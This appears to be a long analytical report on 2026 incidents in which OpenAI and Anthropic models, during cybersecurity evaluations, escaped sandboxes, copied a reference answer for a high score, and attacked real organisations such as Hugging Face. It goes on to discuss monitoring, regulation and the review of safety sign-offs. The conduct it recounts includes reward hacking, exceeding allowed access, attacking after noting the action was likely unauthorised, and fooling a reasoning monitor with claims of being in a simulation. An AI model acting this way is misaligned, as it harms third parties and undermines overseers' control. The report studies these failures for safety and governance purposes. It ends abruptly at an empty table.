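OpenAI had changed its mind because of the training records. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and data sharing between agents that should have been working separately rose sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent broke into the place where OpenAI kept the reference answer, copied the answer and received a high score.

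The design of the tests made matters worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and ExploitGym's developers had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, argues that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness, not a model going rogue. He says such systems are built to hack servers and get round restrictions. Sloppiness explains the missing monitors and the impossible exercises. It explains less well why some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then did it anyway, while others saw the same messages and refused, so OpenAI also needs to find out why its models attacked when they had the opportunity.

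Mowshowitz argued almost the opposite in July, writing in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure and safeguards would not be enough, because developers need to fix how they train models and do not know how. OpenAI's August plan partly addresses this concern. The company is trying to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents without authority. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these tests when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This shows that good instructions suppress the behaviour, but Mowshowitz's objection is that the tendency would still be there.

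The diagnosis determines which other approvals a company has to reopen. OpenAI needed to check its other sandboxes if the fault was a weak sandbox, and if the research model's training was also at fault, it had to reconsider any use of that model or related models that relied on them to stay on task. On 25 July, a month before it published the diagnosis, OpenAI stopped training and using the research model and others derived from it, so it had already begun to act on the possibility that training was at fault.

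### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic, too, had run its tests without the usual safeguards because it assumed its models could not reach the internet, and it had told them so in their instructions. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company, had left an open connection in a test environment that Irregular built, so the models could get online without breaking out. Anthropic's staff searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. In four of the six, the model attacked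 the same company. Anthropic initially managed to reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic used an AI agent to search only the runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and this search missed an incident. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff found another set of runs that had also been connected, and one of them contained a break-in from January. The first search had relied on Anthropic's knowledge of which tests were connected, although the incidents had just shown that this knowledge was unreliable.

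Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in the first search. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It provides much better evidence than the first search, though it still depends on an AI model recognising misconduct by models like itself.

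| AI model | Runs | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
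| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Took the internet for a replica, then realised its mistake and stopped |

Records containing the contrary evidence had existed for months, but nobody had read them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the fact. The evidence was in six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1% would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them, and a sample of 10% would have had about a 47% chance.

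Anthropic had already updated part of its risk model in April, when it decided that its models and its use of agents had outgrown its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But it overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside firms. Its explanation is that a test containing only fictional targets may look low-risk because nothing inside it is real. That view was sensible when a model could do little with an open connection, but it became outdated once the model itself could cause harm.

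Anthropic now wants its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that each exercise has a solution, and monitor runs live. It also wants them to give models limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but a model told it has no access may conclude that whatever it reaches is fake.

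### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

On 30 July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It argued that its models had been misinformed about the internet and had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, which was arguably reasonable. By 31 August it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

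In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of its first account. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and the first reviewers had accepted this.

Anthropic tested the explanation by going back to points in the Mythos 5 transcript, changing the evidence the model saw, and letting it continue from there. If it had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, stronger evidence that the system was real should have made it stop. That evidence made it more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the original evidence, piece by piece, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had no task to complete, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system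 was real.

The same method undermined the most reassuring finding of the July review. Anthropic had been cautiously optimistic because its newest model stopped once it realised that its target was real. When researchers reran that model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases. Anthropic now says the model may have stopped by luck. Few organisations can replay an event many times and count the results.

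Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented every one of these incidents, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on. However, a separate incident suggests that the accidental internet connection was only part of the problem. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access.

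In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such an action only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

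In October OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July to test its expanded monitoring, which is described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes this "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity".

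The monitors' success in the replay is only weak evidence that they would catch something new, although a failure would have been alarming. OpenAI had studied the July incident in detail and improved its monitoring to detect the behaviour it found there. Suppose the new system is either good, catching 90% of serious incidents of any kind, or narrow, catching only 30% because it recognises little beyond what happened in July. A good system might pass the replay 99% of the time and a narrow one 95%. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the chance that the system is good from 50% to 51%.

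The replay also can't show what the responders would have done. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and let the run continue. The 30-minute rule is meant to prevent a repeat, but it will work only if the alarms are accurate enough for tired staff to keep following it. Passing the replay doesn't establish that accuracy, because a system that flagged everything would also pass.

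A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. On the invented figures above, catching one new incident would raise the chance that the system is good from 50% to 75%. But OpenAI could only report an incident it had found, and nobody knows how many it missed. The September incident also resembled the July one in the most important respect, because in both, a model reached the internet from a closed environment.

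Anthropic ran a similar test, which is more informative because the result was worse. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the July behaviour reliably. Its monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation, as had the reviewers who wrote the July diagnosis.

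OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company often builds tests from failures it has already seen, and that it still has to find out whether the results apply in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI is taking some precautions. According to Diario TI's article *OpenAI*, the first layer of monitoring sends a random 5% of the traffic it classifies as harmless to a second reviewer, because OpenAI is still assessing whether that layer can detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour. METR and Redwood also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems, which is a harder test than replaying an old attack because outsiders can invent new ones. They found several weaknesses, as RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reported.

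### What the critics wanted to know

Some of the early criticism concerned disclosure. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". AI executives demanded more detail about how the attack happened. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to show "radical transparency", release the details for others to study, and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

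OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report, which it released about a month later. The report includes a long timeline, describes embarrassing failures, and came out alongside an independent study, so it answers much of the criticism about secrecy. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can check Anthropic's revised diagnosis.

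Fifteen state attorneys general went further, writing to Altman to instruct OpenAI to preserve all material related to the attack, according to Gravestein (2026). They said the incident showed that the company was unable or unwilling to ensure its products were safe. OpenAI's defenders could reply that the agents were not a product, since OpenAI never intended to release the research model and had removed safeguards that its customers' versions have. That distinction would reassure ChatGPT's users more than Hugging Face, because Hugging Face was not a party to the tests and had not accepted any of the risk.

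### Who approved the tests, and what did they know?

The two companies have published far more about what their models did than about what their managers decided. None of the ten chapters in OpenAI's technical report is about how the company approved the tests. The report identifies people only by role, such as an internal team in May, on-call staff in June, and the leaders responsible for incident response in July. OpenAI plans to specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests this was not clear enough before.

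To apply the ex ante standard, a reviewer would need to know more, such as whether the person who allowed the tests to resume on 7 July knew that agents had reached the internet in May. If so, the restart was reckless. If the internal team's observation never reached that person, the restart was a more ordinary mistake, and the serious fault lay in how OpenAI passed on warnings. The remedies also differ, because better monitoring would not help a manager who already had the information and discounted it.

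Anthropic is equally brief about its own approvals. It says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. This approach can encourage reporting, as it did among Danish air traffic controllers, and Anthropic found and disclosed incidents that two of the victims had not noticed. But a company can describe a decision without naming anyone, much as Woolley and Shabman did for New Orleans. Anthropic could say which role approved the tests, what evidence that person had that the environment was sealed, and how much risk they thought they were accepting.

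Legal concerns may be one reason for the gap. With attorneys general asking for records, a company has an incentive to describe its software in detail and its managers vaguely. The wording of OpenAI's two publications of 26 August shows how delicate the subject is. OpenAI says in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the shorter article for the public it says that they "should have", which admits that it fell short.

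Both versions add that this is clear in hindsight, but that is a weaker excuse here than it was at Khobar Towers. The responders on 27 June already knew that the agents were using the package service to communicate and move around the network, so a reviewer can judge the decision to continue by what the responders knew that day.

METR may be able to find some of the missing information about Anthropic. Under an initial eight-week agreement, it can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, whom Anthropic will allow to share confidential information. Its investigators could ask who was supposed to check the connection and whether anyone did.

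## What already obliges an AI developer to reopen a sign-off?

METR can question Anthropic's staff because Anthropic agreed to it. Most rules that now apply to AI developers would not have required either company to re-examine the approvals behind its hacking tests.

If a small fire broke out in the warehouse, an owner with a duty to report incidents would have to tell the authorities, and an assessor's firm with a duty to keep its general policies up to date would have to revise its handbook. Both could comply and still leave the 2015 plan hanging by the lifts. A post-decision review happens only if someone has a duty to revisit the approval itself, and that duty is rarer and usually has looser deadlines.

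### Europe: a duty to update the case for a model

The clearest duty to revisit an approval is in Europe. The EU's AI Act imposes extra obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters assumed the code's safety chapter would affect only about five to 15 companies.

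Under the code, a company reports on each of these models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. In the report, the company explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would fail. If the company later has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the explanation, it must update the report.

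The code gives examples of such grounds. One of the listed conditions might come true, the model might gain new abilities or tools, or people might start using it differently. There might be a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. Better tests might show that the original assessment was inaccurate. The mention of similar models is especially useful because it lets one company's incident be a reason for another to look again. OpenAI's disclosure in July arguably gave every developer of comparable models such a reason, before any of them had found a problem of its own.

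The deadlines are weaker. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the update before releasing the change, and it must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. But if new evidence prompts the update, the company only has to finish within a reasonable time, so it has no precise deadline for reconsidering whether the model should stay in use. Incident reports have much firmer deadlines, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises as two to 15 days for the first report, depending on severity, then an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

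The code connects the review to decisions about developing, releasing and using a model. Companies base these decisions on whether the model's risks are acceptable, according to a separate summary by the Future of Life Institute. If the risks stop being acceptable, the company has to add protections, restrict the model or withdraw it.

These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, obtaining access to models or recalling them. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

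### How OpenAI applies the European rule

In its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) explained how it would meet these duties. OpenAI promises to update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, riskier uses or connections to other systems, and a serious incident.

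OpenAI's list omits near misses and better tests. The code's list only gives examples, so the omission doesn't reduce OpenAI's obligations. But employees who work from the company's list may not think of a near miss as a reason to reopen an approval, and could overlook an event like the alert on 27 June.

For the six-monthly check, OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The first exception follows the code, but it would be a poor test of whether a risk model is outdated, because attackers can find new ways to use an unchanged model. The company would then have to rely on the other duty, which starts only when someone notices the evidence.

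The framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, though in some cases it covers internal models for the risk that they will evade oversight. It is therefore unclear whether the duty to update a model report would have applied to the unreleased research model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

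Those are duties to report incidents and update a general policy. The law comes closer to a review where it requires developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But a developer could send every summary on time without asking whether an earlier approval still made sense.

SB 53 can make a company's own promise enforceable. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). If a company's framework said "we will suspend testing if a model reaches the internet" and the company kept testing after that happened, the state would have a fairly simple case. A company that promised to "consider appropriate action" would be much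 harder to fine. The law therefore gives developers some reason to make their triggers vague.

OpenAI and Anthropic also keep separate documents for legal and voluntary commitments. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in a separate compliance framework. The companies have ordinary reasons to do this, since the laws define risks differently and change at different times. But the separation could make it harder for California to punish a company for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary document.

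New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Like SB 53, it requires them to publish how they manage severe risks. Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits. An auditor could find that a company had skipped a review it promised, but might still approve an outdated risk model.

### Anthropic's scheduled reassessment

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to a post-decision review than anything the state laws require. In the first, *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its own models as "very low but not negligible" and promised that later reports would cover the key decisions it had made since the previous report.

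Anthropic published the second on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. It raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for misalignment in high-stakes settings, which is much the same risk under a new name. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the reason as "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating but had become less certain of them.

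Raising the rating for that reason makes sense, because doubt about a safety argument adds to the total risk. Anthropic also included its own and OpenAI's hacking incidents, which it could have left for the next report because both companies disclosed them after the 15 July cut-off.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz agreed that uncertainty alone justified a risk rating of "low" but doubted several of the arguments behind it. For example, Anthropic relied partly on the claim that its monitoring would detect its models behaving very badly. He pointed out that Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins during its own hacking tests.

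### The eleven months without filters

The August report also corrected the February report. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms through which outside contractors test and rate its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewed suspicious conversations.

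Anthropic had not considered those platforms when it assessed the risk in February. It now rates the risk at that time as "low" instead of "very low", a change that ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) called a quiet retroactive downgrade. February's risk model was wrong from the start, and the evidence was in the organisation's own records, as with the certificate for the stairwell doors.

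To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model check everything the contractors and staff had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and about 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real danger.

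This is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the red-teaming ones. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's requests would have looked like ordinary red-teaming. If four of the 378 transcripts were real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a 28% chance of including any of them, and a reader would still have had to recognize that the attempt was real.

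Anthropic concluded from the gap that there are probably other problems of this kind that it doesn't know about. It published the mistake voluntarily, which it says was partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gap.

The correction still covers only the size of the risk. A reviewer would also want to know whether Anthropic would have given contractors this access, or approved its models on the same terms, if it had known about the missing filters. That is hard to answer because the risk ratings are words. "Low" is worse than "very low", but without a numerical limit nobody can calculate whether the difference should have changed a decision.

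### Who checked the August report?

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The Trust did not request one in August. Anthropic instead gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report omitted or misrepresented anything.

In a review that took 24 minutes, the model judged one section more reassuring than the full record supported and criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an important incident. It also disclosed that senior people had argued over whether to raise the misalignment rating. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but released the report without addressing them in more detail.

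An AI reviewer can read far more internal material in 24 minutes than a person could, and this one found real weaknesses. But the report was about the danger from Claude models, and the reviewer noted that it was a Claude model itself. If Claude had a flaw that Anthropic's staff could not see, the reviewer might have shared it. QinetiQ, the adviser on the Nimrod safety case, was at least a different company from the one whose work it was checking.

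### Changing the rule instead of the approval

Between the two reports, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which used to cover models that could "significantly help" people make them and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that its models might give relevant groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

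A model could therefore have crossed the old threshold but not cross the new one, even though neither the model nor the danger has changed. Anthropic could reasonably answer that "significantly help" was too vague, since a good textbook might qualify. Mowshowitz accepts that a company must sometimes relax a rule, because otherwise it would never dare to write a strict one, but he wants much stronger reasons when a model is about to trigger the rule. He also expects Anthropic to hold back an obviously dangerous model whatever the wording, which makes the thresholds less important and harder for outsiders to rely on.

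A company that changes a threshold should therefore test its current models against both the old and new versions and publish the results. If a model fails the old version and passes the new one, the company can defend the change openly. Without these tests, the company may decide whether a model is acceptable through a routine policy update, when it should have decided that in a review of the model.

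### OpenAI and Google: review before the next step

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

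In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to release. These reviews give the company points at which it can stop a model, and it did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But they don't cover a model that stays at the same stage. The tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face were part of research, and OpenAI did not have to move a model to the next stage to restart them on 7 July.

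Two newer measures at OpenAI could help a developer reopen or suspend an approval. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models constantly try to escape from its research systems, reach the internet or contact agents they should not be able to reach. A successful attempt would disprove a key assumption behind every approval that relied on those systems, so it would be an excellent trigger for reopening those approvals if OpenAI committed to reviewing them. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order, which makes it easy to suspend an approval if someone gives that order.

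Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Google must judge a model's safety case adequate before general release if the model has reached a critical capability level. Google then expects to update the safety case as it learns more from adversarial testing and revises its threat models. This is close to the right duty, but it has no fixed deadline.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who reviews | What the public sees | Who can withdraw approval |
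|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Something materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | A reasonable time, plus six-monthly updates for the most capable models | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | A summary, if needed to manage the risk | The developer or the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The developer reports to the state, with no duty to review the approval | The framework and reports on new models | The developer, though the state can fine it |
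| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours | The developer reports to the state, with no duty to review the approval | The framework | The developer, though the state can fine it |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | The calendar | Every three to six months | Anthropic, and outsiders in some cases | The report, with redactions | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | A model is ready for the next stage | Before it moves | OpenAI, sometimes with its Safety Advisory Group | Details of assessments at launch | OpenAI |
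| Google DeepMind's safety cases | New test results or a revised threat model | None fixed | Google | Model cards | Google |

The Commission is the only outside body in the table that can take a model off the market. It depends heavily on what developers tell it, and the public can't easily check whether a company updated its model report after an incident, because the full reports are confidential.

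### How firm are the companies' promises?

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could have improved a great deal by using existing practices.

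The most worrying result for post-decision reviews is that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. They had chosen risk categories in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking, but had not defined a process for detecting threats that emerged later. Unless a company looks for new evidence, a duty to act on it achieves little. The researchers argue that companies need to keep checking safeguards throughout a model's life.

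Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The researchers found some had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, and their practice may be better or worse. They also involve judgement, and a young industry could hardly be expected to match nuclear power. Some are out of date, because Anthropic has since introduced Risk Reports and OpenAI has published its Frontier Governance Framework. But the discretionary language remains. In the newer document, OpenAI promises to update a model report "as appropriate" and says that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it has reason to think a model's risks have changed. This wording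 leaves unclear whether anyone is obliged to run the tests when there is such a reason.

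## How could a review of an AI deployment sign-off be carried out?

A developer can decide in advance when to review an approval, without waiting for a law to require it. The best time to decide is the day of the sign-off, while the people who know the assumptions behind it are still available. Planners, intelligence analysts and safety engineers have worked out about half of a usable procedure. The rest has to be proposed, based on what went wrong in cases such as the Nimrod, the 737 MAX and the attack on Hugging Face.

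### What to write down at sign-off

The approvers should start with the key assumptions, many of which nobody will have written down. In its 1993 report on assumption-based planning, RAND advised planners to look for them in documents, in interviews and in how people actually work.

Besides signposts, planners prepare two kinds of precaution for assumptions that might fail. Shaping actions make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions limit the damage if it fails. In RAND's book on the method, Dewar gives the example of someone who has to drive an unreliable car to a dinner date, and who could take it to a garage (shaping) or arrange to borrow a neighbour's car (hedging). He observes that people usually think of shaping actions more easily. That fits OpenAI's response in July 2026, when it repaired the package service that its agents had taken over but did not switch on its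 monitors for the hacking tests.

Dewar also suggests showing the list to someone new, with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. A newcomer may add one that seemed too obvious to mention. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturing company's head of planning that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. He was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished, and although the downturn was less of a surprise than it would have been, the company was still not ready.

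Intelligence analysts use a similar exercise. According to *Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary of the technique, a group writes out its current judgement for everyone to see, lists every premise that must be true for the judgement to hold, and challenges each one. The exercise is most useful at the start of a project, but it also helps when a group has worked on an issue long enough to form a strong mind-set. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* describes such mind-sets as a constant problem in intelligence work. A team that has approved four AI models in a row for the same reason has probably formed a strong mind-set too.

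Each assumption needs its evidence beside it, along with the date the evidence was collected. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and found that many did not specify how recent their evidence was. At most 11 of the studies (10%) linked safety claims to monitoring of the system in use. Without that link, monitoring data could contradict a safety case without giving anyone a reason to reopen it.

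The survey stops at August 2025, and a few of its studies are not about AI. It covers what researchers have designed, which may differ from what companies do. The missing link between monitoring and safety evidence seems technically feasible, since *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), another review, describes work in which monitoring a running system can trigger new safety tests and updates to the evidence.

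The approvers should also state beforehand what result would change their minds, because a company that sees its results first can choose a limit it has already met. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of them from Amazon, tested whether an AI model helped non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* argues for fixing in advance who counts as a non-expert, which attacks are in scope and how to decide whether a difference matters. The researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks, and the findings were used in decisions about safeguards and deployment.

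One proposal is for approvers to record who disagreed, why, and what evidence would settle the matter. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, but that gave the company little to act on. A tester who writes "try this on people asking whether to stop their medication" gives the company something to check, and a later reviewer can see whether anyone checked it.

### When should a safety case expire?

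*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that a safety case must specify the scope in which it is valid. A developer can do this and still leave the expiry date vague, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found. The review examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause such harm, a model would need both great skill at stealth and an understanding of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

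DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was informal and did not depend on anything measurable. They were more concerned that developers are trying to build several of the abilities that the safety case assumed were missing. A model that understands its situation and plans creatively is a better product, so an AI developer's ordinary work brings closer the point at which a safety case like this one no longer holds.

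The reviewers want developers to name the events that require a reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in ability, a wider deployment or new information about threats. The reviewers also want a channel for reporting near misses and odd behaviour to the people who maintain the safety case. Developers should state the model version, setting and level of ability beyond which the safety case's argument no longer holds.

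When a developer should reopen an approval depends on the threat model. If severe harm requires stealth, the developer should watch for rising scores on stealth tests, but the reviewers doubted that stealth is necessary. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had been hiding anything. The reviewers attributed the harm to access to a privileged route and the failure of ordinary controls. A developer who accepts this should reopen an approval when a model gains permission to change widely used software, even if its stealth score has not changed.

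In DeepMind's defence, the reviewers judged its safety case by the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it to approve Gemini or had published it only as research. They also called the safety case unusually explicit for a public justification, which is partly why they could find so much to criticise.

### An invented sign-off based on a real trial

Suppose a small developer releases a general-purpose AI model through its own website on 14 April 2026. Its managers want to be confident that the model would not give a novice much help in making a dangerous virus, so they consult *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

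That trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without instruction on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

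The trial does not establish that AI fails to help novices in the laboratory, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. By pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly hindered participants or more than doubled their success rate. Hong and colleagues warned that their results might not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

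The invented company's managers read the whole paper and write this record.

| Item | Entry on 14 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Key assumption | This model gives a novice no more help in the laboratory than the models in the trial did |
| Evidence | The trial, and the company's own test, in which its model scored about the same on biology questions as the main models in the trial |
| When people collected it | June to August 2025 for the trial, March 2026 for the test |
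| Limit | A 20% chance that the model more than doubles a novice's success at a typical laboratory task |
| Dissent | A staff biologist objects that nobody has tried this model in a laboratory |
| Reopening triggers | A higher biology score in a later version, a new scientific tool, a new laboratory trial, or 14 October 2026 at the latest |

The dates are useful because they show that the paper's data were almost eight months old at the release, though the paper itself was only eight weeks old. The managers also left GPT-5 out of their comparison because participants had it for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions.

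If the uncertainty in the trial follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the published interval implies about a 13% chance that AI more than doubled success at a typical task. This is below the 20% limit, so the new model passes if the key assumption holds. The margin is small, because a model about 10% more helpful than those in the trial would reach the limit.

The developer of a leading model could hardly have used this argument in April 2026. Its own tests would probably have shown its model to be well ahead of those from mid-2025, so the key assumption would have stopped holding before the release. The trial would still be good evidence about the older models, but the developer would have needed a different reason to release the new one.

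### Reopening the approval

On 6 July the invented company's product team connects the model to a program that finds and corrects errors in DNA sequences. This is on the list of changes that trigger a reopening of the sign-off, but the team has never seen the list. On 31 August a safety engineer reads about the new feature in a company newsletter and asks for a review.

| Step | Where it comes from |
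|---|---|
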